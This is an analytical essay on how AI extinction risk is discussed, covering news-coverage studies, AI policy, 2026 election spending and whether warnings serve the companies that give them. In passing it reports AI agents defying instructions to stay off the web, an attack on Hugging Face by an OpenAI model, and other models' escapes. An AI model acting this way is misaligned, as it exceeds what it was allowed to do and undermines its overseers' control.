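The press is one possible route, and people on both sides tend to overestimate how much of its AI coverage is about extinction. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language online news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to find the 16,312 articles that reported at least one harm from AI and to sort the harms into categories. An article could count in more than one category.

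| Kind of harm | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and election deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

GPT-4o sorted the harms only roughly, scoring 0.60 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy across all categories, though it caught at least 70% of the harms in each category shown here. If it missed 30% of the existential harms and made no other mistakes, their true share would be about 10%. The sample also leaves out most articles behind paywalls.

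*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers 12,385 articles from six countries, 7,893 of them American, and compares the American outlets by political leaning. Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk somewhat more than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of articles against 6.8%. In articles about AI failing, left-leaning outlets tended to write about chatbots with crude safeguards, and right-leaning outlets about the annihilation of humankind or losing control of civilisation.

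Right-leaning outlets mentioned discrimination or toxic content in 36.1% of their articles, and left-leaning outlets in 24.9%. The right-leaning articles included complaints that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. The left-leaning ones covered mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and a woman whom police wrongly arrested when she was eight months pregnant. A count of articles about "bias" is therefore little help in judging whether readers of different outlets have heard of the same problem. The figures for right-leaning outlets are also less certain because they come from only about 460 articles.

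In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) had two language models state the moral of each of 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The morals of North American articles leaned towards scepticism, risk, exploitation and greed, and away from progress and cooperation.

North American journalists write negatively about most subjects, and slightly less so about AI. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in other regions. The study also looked at 4,000 articles that turned up in the same search but weren't really about AI, and about 41% of the North American ones were negative.

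North American stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely than others to carry a cautionary moral, and the gap shrank to 5 points after adjusting for negative tone. That adjustment probably removes too much, because it also takes out some real concern about AI. A story about a wrongful arrest, for example, is negative because of what the software did. The comparison with other news is more convincing.

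All three datasets end in the autumn of 2024, so they can't show how newspapers covered the break-ins and resignations of 2026. None of the figures above shows whether extinction stories displaced other stories.

### Did present harms lose out?

The experiments on individuals found little sign that headlines about extinction make readers care less about present harms. The institutional version of the distraction hypothesis instead predicts that ministries, newspapers and foundations will spend less time and money on present harms because they are spending more on extinction risk.

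People who argue about whether talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms often don't say whether they mean the amount of coverage or its share. Suppose newspapers print 100 stories about AI in a month, 40 of them about present harms. A year later they print 300 in a month, with 90 about present harms and 60 about extinction. Coverage of present harms has more than doubled, but its share has fallen from 40% to 30%, so both sides can cite accurate figures.

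There is some evidence that existential risk distracts ministers from present harms. When Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects close to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies were already handling present harms. That division of labour is reasonable provided those bodies get as much attention from ministers, which seems unlikely.

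Policymakers, however, have continued to address AI's present harms. Biden's executive order came out the same week as the summit and dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy in the months after the extinction statement. The AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including social scoring. In the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 other AI bills, many about present problems such as deepfakes.

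Funding for work on AI's present harms rose too, at least at first. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group another $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's annual support for DAIR rose by about two-thirds. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, with no stated deadline. Coefficient Giving gave about the same amount to work on advanced AI in roughly two years.

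Public interest in AI ethics has not obviously declined either. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after the burst of news coverage of extinction risk in spring 2023 than in the months before it.

None of this evidence establishes what caused what. ChatGPT and GPT-4 increased general interest in AI, so attention to extinction and to bias could have risen together even if each drew some attention away from the other. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the extinction statement. Funding for present harms might have grown faster, or it might have grown more slowly if the foundations made their promise partly in response to the talk of doom.

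Researchers could test this better by finding days when an extinction story broke for reasons unrelated to other AI news, such as a famous scientist's resignation, and checking whether the number of articles about bias fell over the next two weeks compared with articles about other technology. The method would work for newspapers but not for legislation, which is too slow and rare.

The largest reversal since then came in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. This ended both its protections against discrimination and its reporting rules for powerful models. If concern about extinction had been crowding out concern about bias, the reporting rules should have survived. The likely explanation is that the administration thought both kinds of rules would slow America down.

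### A race, or a normal technology

Trump's replacement order said that the United States must "act decisively to retain global leadership" in AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite it as an example of treating AI policy as a contest that one country can win only if another loses. This frame favours light regulation, quick approval of data centres and a single national rule in place of state laws. It can also favour restrictions, such as limits on selling advanced chips to China.

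One argument against American restraint is that China will build the most powerful systems whatever America does, so restraint would only hand China the lead. This assumes that China is racing to build them too. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe Chinese policy as tied mainly to economic modernisation and social stability, which is a somewhat different goal. But if each government acts on the belief that the other is racing, that can start a race.

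Describing AI development as a race also assumes that advanced AI can be controlled, in which case coming first may be worth a lot. If Yudkowsky is right, the winner dies with everybody else, and the race is a reason for a treaty. A government can't work out which is true from talk of a race.

The other main alternative to talk of extinction comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades, because firms had to reorganise and regulators had to catch up. Factories took about 40 years to get much out of electric motors. On this view, people will have time to notice problems and fix them.

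Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning stronger defences, better monitoring and institutions that can cope with surprises. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few licensed companies, because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure. A government that accepted this view would focus on the hospitals, courts and employers that use AI, and would do little to stop anyone from training a model.

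Their case depends on slow adoption, and the evidence on that is mixed, as the different results from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest. It is weakest for harms that don't need adoption, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's model, which didn't require any firm to reorganise first. Still, the aftermath roughly fits the idea of resilience, since the victims survived and companies changed their procedures.

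### From "pause" to "pace"

By 2023, people already routinely argued about AI in terms of whether to slow it down or speed it up. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 AI professionals, some in 2021 and the rest in 2023. They found three main disputes: how to build AI, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and how to use it, especially whether to slow down. They warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote because people fall back on a familiar frame.

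In 2026, people who wanted to slow AI development switched to the verb "pace". A July letter from employees was titled *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Dario Amodei called his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also accept such evaluators.

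The 2023 letter asked for a pause with a minimum length, but a company can say it is "pacing" itself at almost any speed. That vagueness probably made it easier for Altman to agree. The commitment to let in evaluators is more concrete, because outsiders can check whether the evaluators are there and what they may publish.

Trump rejected the idea within days. Axios reported that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He was applying the word to himself, whereas von der Leyen had used it in 2023 for rules that bind companies.

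The movement's preferred term, "superintelligence", has entered official documents. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A few days earlier the American government had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. American officials said both sides had agreed to the term, but China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement.

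In 2025 the Future of Life Institute's signatories wanted to ban "superintelligence". In the accord, companies promise to manage it themselves. Campaigners can fairly say that no president would have signed a document containing the word in 2023, but governments have adopted the term without the ban.

### "Doomer", and the money behind both sides

The word "doomer" turned into a political label as AI policy became partisan. In August 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. The label is useful because it groups very different people together. Yudkowsky wants an international ban, while Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote a state law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Calling both men doomers makes the reporting law sound like the ban.

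Campaign groups tended to use softer language. Leading the Future (2025), a network of political committees that wants light national regulation, said it would back candidates who "don't play ideological games with America's economic and national security future". Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that the network's first advertisement, for a Texas Republican, promoted American technology investment in the race to beat China and did not mention AI directly. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) described the network's candidates as opponents of a "patchwork" of state rules, a word that critics of those rules prefer.

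Their opponents used labels too. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat in a June congressional primary, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, promised to protect Americans from "AI billionaires". These labels are claims about people's motives, just as "doomer" is a claim about a person's temperament.

Leading the Future's main rival was Public First, which wants stricter oversight. The figures below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

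| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known donors | Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, about half of the money raised by the summer |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million by the summer |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

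The success rates, 85% and 59%, aren't comparable because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, and two of its races were still uncalled at the time of that count. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost. The worst result was in South Carolina, which Trump carried by 18 points in 2024. Republican senator Darline Graham lost there after two industry-linked committees spent a combined $4.8 million supporting her, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

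Bores lost his race even though his supporters at Public First outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one. Industry money alone therefore can't explain his defeat, which is often cited as proof of what that money can do.

Both networks focused on the primaries, where fewer people vote and an unknown candidate gains more from advertising. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis of election filings by The Intercept, which found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries by late October, and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The Intercept thought the industry had pulled back once it saw how voters felt about data centres.

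The campaign over AI in November had little to do with extinction. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats in Texas and Ohio who beat Republican incumbents partly by campaigning on unease about data centres. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but that view can come from concern about electricity bills. Other exit polling found that 56% considered AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote, while HR NEWS reported just before the election that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. Both can be true, because it is easier to call something a major factor when a pollster names it than to rank it above prices or health care.

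AI's effect is also hard to separate from everything else that helped the Democrats that night. They won nearly everywhere, including in places where AI was hardly an issue. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, about four times as much as the two AI networks together.

The networks' main dispute is now before Congress. Leading the Future wants one national law that overrides state laws, while its opponents want states to keep the right to make their own. New members who will vote on the issue include Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener, who wrote two of the most sweeping state laws.

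## Whether warnings serve the people who give them

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic had supplied about half of the money that Public First raised to elect supporters of stricter AI rules. Critics find it suspicious when an AI company pays to promote AI regulation, and more so when its chief executive says that AI might kill everybody. They often make the broad accusation that the companies talk about danger because it suits them, which could be true in at least four ways. Each would leave different evidence.

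| Version | How the speaker gains | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | A machine that could end civilisation sounds worth buying or investing in | Customers or investors respond to warnings, and companies use danger to sell |
| Distraction | Lawmakers who worry about the distant future leave today's products alone | Companies raise distant dangers when rules on present harms are near, and those rules suffer |
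| Capture | Frightened governments write rules that only large companies can meet | Companies that warn also lobby for strict rules, and smaller rivals lose out |
| Career | Warnings bring a person money, fame or a job | People who warn end up better off than if they had kept quiet |

The versions don't fit together very well. A company that hopes to distract lawmakers wants them to leave AI alone, while one that hopes to shut out rivals wants them to regulate it heavily.

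### Danger as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word *criti-hype* in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", as Jacobin quotes him. Such critics accept a company's sales claims and then condemn them. Techdirt gives the example of critics who said that targeted advertising on Facebook had decided the 2016 election, and who were therefore also telling advertisers that it worked extremely well.

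Vinsel defines criti-hype by its effect, so it can occur without anyone planning it. Journalists can benefit from it as much as companies do, and Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* admits that the site's technology desk was "often fond of" it. Richard Seymour stretched the term in September 2026 by applying it to Anthropic's researchers, because the sales claims they repeat are their own employer's.

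The criti-hype label also assumes that the technology is weaker than the critic says. If a company's boasts are accurate, a critic who repeats them is just well informed. Seymour therefore has to argue about the machines themselves, and he writes that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of his article, reports that he sees the Hugging Face attack as software doing what engineers had set it up to do, after they loosened its restrictions for a test. Leigh Phillips answered the criti-hype argument a day later in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), and pointed out that the agents had defied explicit instructions to stay off the web. Seymour may be right that nothing inside the model wanted anything, but a system can pursue a target without wanting anything, as a heat-seeking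 missile does.

Critics like to cite GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019, as an early case. It could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly convincing prose. OpenAI said it was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam, and at first released only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Parmy Olson writes in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (The Straits Times) that nothing came of the release except "greater intrigue into what OpenAI was building".

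The timing of OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 fits the claim that it was advertising. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. But OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, and it had warned about spam rather than extinction. By the end of 2019, the industry knew that holding back a model attracts press coverage. Anthropic must have known this too when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

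Newport and Smith both compare AI to a dangerous consumer product. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may burst into flames, and that it can't do anything about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He calls such behaviour "doom trolling". Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, imagines a microwave oven that cooks dinner perfectly and paralyses the family. Newport is accusing the companies of irresponsibility, while Smith argues that danger is a hopeless way to sell a product. If the comparisons are good, they support Smith's point more than Newport's, because nobody would buy the truck.

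These comparisons are imperfect, and a fighter jet would be a better one than a truck. Fire is a defect in a truck, whereas an AI system would be dangerous because of the same abilities that make it useful. The journalist Brian Merchant, quoted by Techdirt, made this point in 2023, arguing that companies needn't fear scaring off customers when they are selling "fearsome power".

Serazio, writing in October, agrees with Merchant. He jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. But his best evidence points the other way, because companies apparently leave the end of the world out of the advertising they pay for. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The commercials suggest using AI to organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or help with a eulogy.

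Investors are a likelier audience. Anthropic's prospectus for its November share sale mentioned existential risk, and the sale shows at least that such language doesn't drive them away. The company had aimed for $70 to $78 a share and sold at $83, and the price closed at $97.17 on the first day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record*. But lawyers list risks in a prospectus largely because shareholders can sue over any that are left out.

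Sales growth is also an obvious rival explanation for the price. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. An analyst at Zacks said he had never seen a company grow so fast and become so dominant. The doubters in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* asked whether the growth could last and whether cheaper open-source tools would undercut it. Investors can see from the rise in sales that the product is powerful, without a prediction of extinction.

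An *event study*, which compares a share's movement on the day of some news with the whole market's, would be a better test. If warnings of danger convince investors that AI is powerful, shares in listed AI companies should have beaten the market when a prominent insider gave one. Since November, researchers have been able to check this with Anthropic's own shares. Serazio's claim about investors is plausible but unproven until somebody runs such a study, and his claim about customers looks weak.

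Recruits are another possible audience for the warnings. A company that says it takes extinction seriously can hire gifted people who would otherwise refuse to build AI, and that may be worth more to it than press coverage.

### Tomorrow's danger and today's products

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that warnings are a distraction. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decisions. He begins with the tobacco industry. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to the evidence on smoking by calling for more research. Other industries copied them. He thinks AI companies have done something new by talking about enormous future dangers so that the present ones look small.

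Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023, while politicians were negotiating the AI Act, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium that none of them observed. In her Strasbourg speech that September, von der Leyen also praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken the AI Act.

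Parts of this argument are wrong. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the March letter, so they broke no promise by carrying on. Musk had signed it, and his case is much worse than Kayser-Bril suggests, because he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks earlier. But starting a laboratory and asking the leading ones to stop looks more like an attempt to catch up than an attempt to change the subject.

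The Commission proposed its main package to loosen the AI Act in November 2025, more than two years after the speech. The package delayed the duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and left the duties for the most powerful general-purpose models in force. This is probably better evidence for the distraction version than anything in the article, because the delayed rules were the ones on present harms. Still, the Commission's stated reasons were competitiveness and simpler rules, and a company could lobby for those without mentioning extinction. The duties on powerful models are also a problem for the theory that companies talked about extinction to escape regulation, since that talk helped to produce regulation of the products they sell.

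The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* makes a subtler version of this argument, borrowing Dan Davies's phrase "accountability sink" for an arrangement that lets people pass on blame until nobody has to take it. It argues that discussing what an AI might decide to do draws attention away from what its makers are choosing to do now. That could well happen in a newspaper, but in court the warnings might make blame harder to avoid, because a company that has warned for years that its models could escape can't easily claim, after one does, that nobody could have foreseen it.

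Employers may gain more from alarming talk than AI companies do. Seymour argues that the prospect of automation can hold down wages even where machines can't yet do the work. Olson similarly describes companies that blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway, a practice that even Altman complained about as "AI washing". She cites a survey of 6,000 executives in which 90% of businesses reported no effect of AI on employment over three years. The survey came out in March 2026, so it doesn't cover systems released since, but it suggests that some employers were using AI as an excuse.

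### Rules that keep rivals out

The fear of regulatory capture has a good historical precedent. Erick Erickson's column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) recalls the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new competitor on the main routes. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) accuses Anthropic of planning something similar, with auditors tied to the company by money and personal connections. It also repeats a joke that retitles Amodei's essay on pacing "We Must Regulate My Competition".

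The airline board could refuse newcomers, so the comparable power in AI would be licensing. Altman asked for this in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. His request is the best single piece of evidence for the regulatory capture argument. In May 2025, however, he told senators that a European-style system of advance approval would be "disastrous", and OpenAI's position has shifted again since.

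Much of the companies' lobbying has been against rules. In 2023, while Altman was on a world tour calling for regulation, *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed the narrower law that replaced SB 1047. Most of these companies did not act as if they wanted strict rules in order to crush small rivals.

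The California and New York laws place their main duties on the largest developers, so if anything they give smaller rivals a slight advantage. The White House accord suits all six companies that signed it, because it is voluntary. The regulatory capture argument, that companies seek rules that hurt their competitors, fits chip exports better. Anthropic has campaigned for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies are among its competitors.

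A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to a few congressional offices leaked this autumn, giving the clearest look at the company's lobbying. The bill would have overridden some state laws on AI safety. It would also have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and poor safeguards, if an independent evaluator's assessment supported this. Zvi Mowshowitz attacked the bill in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, and wrote in *AI #191* that it resembled another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but was weaker.

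Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the company had said since 2024 that Congress should override state laws only with a very strong national standard. He said the draft left child protection, whistleblowing and liability largely to the states, and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz answered that the draft had contained no such standard.

This is embarrassing for Anthropic, but it's poor evidence of regulatory capture. Under the draft, a new company would have needed no permission to enter the market, and the government would have had to persuade a judge before blocking anyone. Replacing stricter state rules with a weak national one would have helped both Anthropic and its rivals. The draft looks like ordinary lobbying by a company that expects to be regulated.

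Amodei's public proposals go further than the draft did. On 30 November he set out five principles for legislation, which Hot Air summarises. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, government agencies or organisations they license would test it, and the government could block its release or even its internal use. The legislation would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

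A speed limit on AI development would constrain the leading company most, but it could also protect that company's lead, because companies held to the same pace would stay in the same order. So the joke about regulating the competition has some force. Hot Air's complaint about the evaluators does too, although it offers more insinuation than proof. The field is small, and many qualified evaluators have worked for one of the companies or share friends with people who do. Governments bar accountants from auditing clients in which they have a stake, and could apply a similar rule to AI evaluators without first determining Amodei's motives.

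### What Jacob Coxon gained

Jacob Coxon was 27 and had worked at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and that "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Phillips reports that the Hugging Face attack, and similar escapes by other companies' models, prompted him to leave.

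His colleagues agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, said the company was trying to prevent human extinction but had not yet solved the problem. In *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) writes that Coxon put the chance of extinction at about 10% and that Amodei publicly endorsed the assessment. According to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was "not unreasonable".

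Employers seldom endorse the views of someone who has just called them reckless, so some people took the agreement as a sign that the episode was staged. Seymour called Hubinger's statement "officially sanctioned, even approved". In a post on X that Phillips quotes, he dismissed AI risk as a "PR game" that had gone on for more than a decade. He was more careful in his article, where he accepted that Coxon and Hubinger probably believed everything they said. Philip Ball, writing in Prospect, also stopped short of alleging a stunt, but complained that journalists had asked far too little about where the claims came from and had assumed that the people who build a technology must know best.

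In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz draws the opposite conclusion about the companies. He says they discourage current staff from talking about extinction, mostly through social pressure, and that Anthropic's employees sometimes also lack permission to do so. If warnings were good marketing, he argues, companies wouldn't censor them. His argument has some merit, but a company can like a message and still want to control who delivers it. Most employees at most companies need permission to talk to the press, even about products the company wants to sell.

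The resignation was strange publicity for Anthropic. A pollster quoted by Mowshowitz found that attention to AI as a political issue grew as much in one week as in the whole previous year, though AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. In another poll, nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon told a crowd outside its headquarters that the technology threatened their lives.

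Coxon also probably gave up millions of dollars in shares, as Scott Alexander notes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He left about ten weeks before a share sale that made many of his former colleagues rich. But he became famous, and may build a career on that. Robert O'Callahan is still almost unknown, though he too gave up a job, one he said he enjoyed, on a Google team designing faster and cheaper AI chips. He left because he thought AI was already moving too fast.

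People at nonprofits also have an interest. The Contrarian points out that MIRI and similar groups have received many millions of dollars from Silicon Valley. A MIRI researcher who came to think AI was safe would need a new job, although she could probably find a much better-paid one at an AI company.

The founders of Anthropic have gained the most. Between them they sold more than 23 million shares at $83, for about $1.9 billion, and Hindustan Times puts the net worth of each of the seven at over $20 billion. They have pledged 80% of their shares in the company to charity, but a fifth of $20 billion is still $4 billion. Some of the donations will presumably go to AI safety groups, which will then have their own reason to care about the share price.

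None of this shows that the warnings made the founders rich. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, describes the pressure that shareholders will put on the company to make profits. But a special class of shares gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026), so they can outvote all the other shareholders combined. From now on, it will therefore be harder for them to blame anyone else if they stop giving warnings.

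### Alexander's three answers

Alexander's essay of 15 October is the fullest reply to all this. He calls the stories about advertising, distraction and capture "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

**Independent experts are as worried as company staff.** He cites the extinction estimates in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, whose respondents were mostly academics, and notes that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. He also points to Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and to people who left AI companies, such as Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company.

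Alexander gives no comparable figure for company employees, so "just as concerned" is a guess. He also says Hinton wasn't affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton had spent ten years at Google and Alexander himself mentions that Hinton quit. Several of the people who left belong to the same movement, so they aren't independent of one another. But the academics in the survey are enough to refute the claim that only people with something to sell are worried.

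Warnings from people with no financial stake in AI don't refute the claim that companies use worry about AI to sell things. Dermatologists who own no shares in sunscreen companies agree with sunscreen makers about skin cancer, but the makers still mention it to sell sunscreen.

**The company leaders said the same thing before they had companies.** This is Alexander's best argument. In October 2013 Amodei joined Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in a discussion of strategy on the danger from superintelligence, the record of which runs to 62 pages. He had no job in technology at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that he hoped AI developers could cooperate on safety as more of them joined in. That year he also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work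 with an international body. In *The New Yorker*'s account, which Alexander quotes, Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded by repeatedly asking how they could raise more money and win.

Nine years before he wrote about pacing, Amodei was worried about a race and wanted laboratories to coordinate. Similarly, Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he co-founded OpenAI that December.

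Private documents support this too. In the tobacco case, papers released through lawsuits showed that executives had privately known what they publicly doubted. The equivalent here would be a memo in which the people who warn about extinction tell each other the risk is nonsense. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made many old emails public. In one from May 2015, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first.

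That email is good evidence that Altman meant it, but it also supports Seymour's most interesting claim, that "The risk is the justification". On this account, people who sincerely fear AI conclude that it will be safest in the hands of people like themselves, and then raise money to build it. The fear helped to attract OpenAI's first donors, and OpenAI and later Anthropic have kept drawing the same convenient conclusion from it.

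Someone can therefore hold a view for years, find that it has become profitable, and start to express it more often. A warning *benefits* the speaker if she ends up better off for giving it. She gives it *because* it benefits her only if, without the benefit, she would have kept quiet or said something different. Amodei held his basic belief when it brought him nothing, so profit can't explain the belief, though it might explain when and how forcefully he speaks. The break-ins of the summer explain the timing of his September essay at least as well.

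If self-interest has swayed him, it has most likely done so in his choice of remedy. Huamani reports that he compared AI development to a car that could do 200 miles an hour, which Anthropic would drive at 90 while it learns to do so safely. He has also said that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He doesn't propose that it stop developing AI. He may be right that a cautious company in the lead is better than a careless one, but a person in his position would want that to be true, so he would do well to have it checked by people who don't have the same stake in the answer.

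**Warning about AI risk would be a very poor way for a company to look powerful**, when it could publish its test scores instead. Most of what has happened since the summer supports Alexander's argument. The warnings have helped turn voters against the industry, given staff a reason to resign, and encouraged politicians such as Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who plan a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

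This is reasonable, but companies do adopt foolish strategies, and this one looked much less foolish earlier on. Between 2023 and 2025 executives warned about extinction, collected record investments and faced few binding rules. A strategy can also work on one audience and fail with another, since investors may hear "powerful" where voters hear "dangerous". The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales without needing to meet, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the bans were good for business. Kayser-Bril similarly thinks AI executives probably never agreed on a plan and simply noticed that the message worked. Alexander's third argument is strong against a conspiracy but much weaker against this kind of drift.

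### The people who say there is little to fear

Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI in a 2023 essay. In his account, the Baptists were people who sincerely believed AI could be catastrophic, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit from regulation. He didn't dwell on investors like himself, who would profit if AI were not regulated.

Businesses with a dangerous product usually play down the danger, as Kayser-Bril says of the tobacco and nuclear industries. Anyone who judges claims about AI by the speaker's interests should therefore be at least as suspicious of reassurance as of warnings. The table applies to each person the question that Alexander asked of Amodei.

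| Person | View of the danger | Interest | Did the view come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Could well be catastrophic | Anthropic shares worth over $20 billion | Yes, by 2013 |
| Sam Altman | The same, though he says it less often now | Runs OpenAI | Yes, by early 2015 |
| Yann LeCun | Overblown | A $3 billion AI company, and before that a senior job at Meta | Before the company, yes; before the job, unclear |
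| Marc Andreessen | AI will save the world | Invests in AI companies | No, he was already investing in technology |
| Jensen Huang | Talk of doom does harm | Ran Nvidia, which sells the chips, until November 2026 | No, he had run it since 1993 |

LeCun deserves the same defence that Alexander gives Amodei. He argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that people needn't fear a machine takeover, years before he had a company of his own. That company is betting on an alternative to today's language models, so he gains if investors think those models are a dead end. But he presumably started the company because he believed this. A sceptic who accepts that explanation for LeCun should accept it for Anthropic's founders.

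In 2025 Huang said Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, a charge Amodei denied. This is the capture argument in brief. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips to nearly everyone who trains large models, so a general slowdown would cost it a great deal of money. Amodei's warnings did not stop Nvidia from investing in Anthropic, however. It was among the companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the public one.

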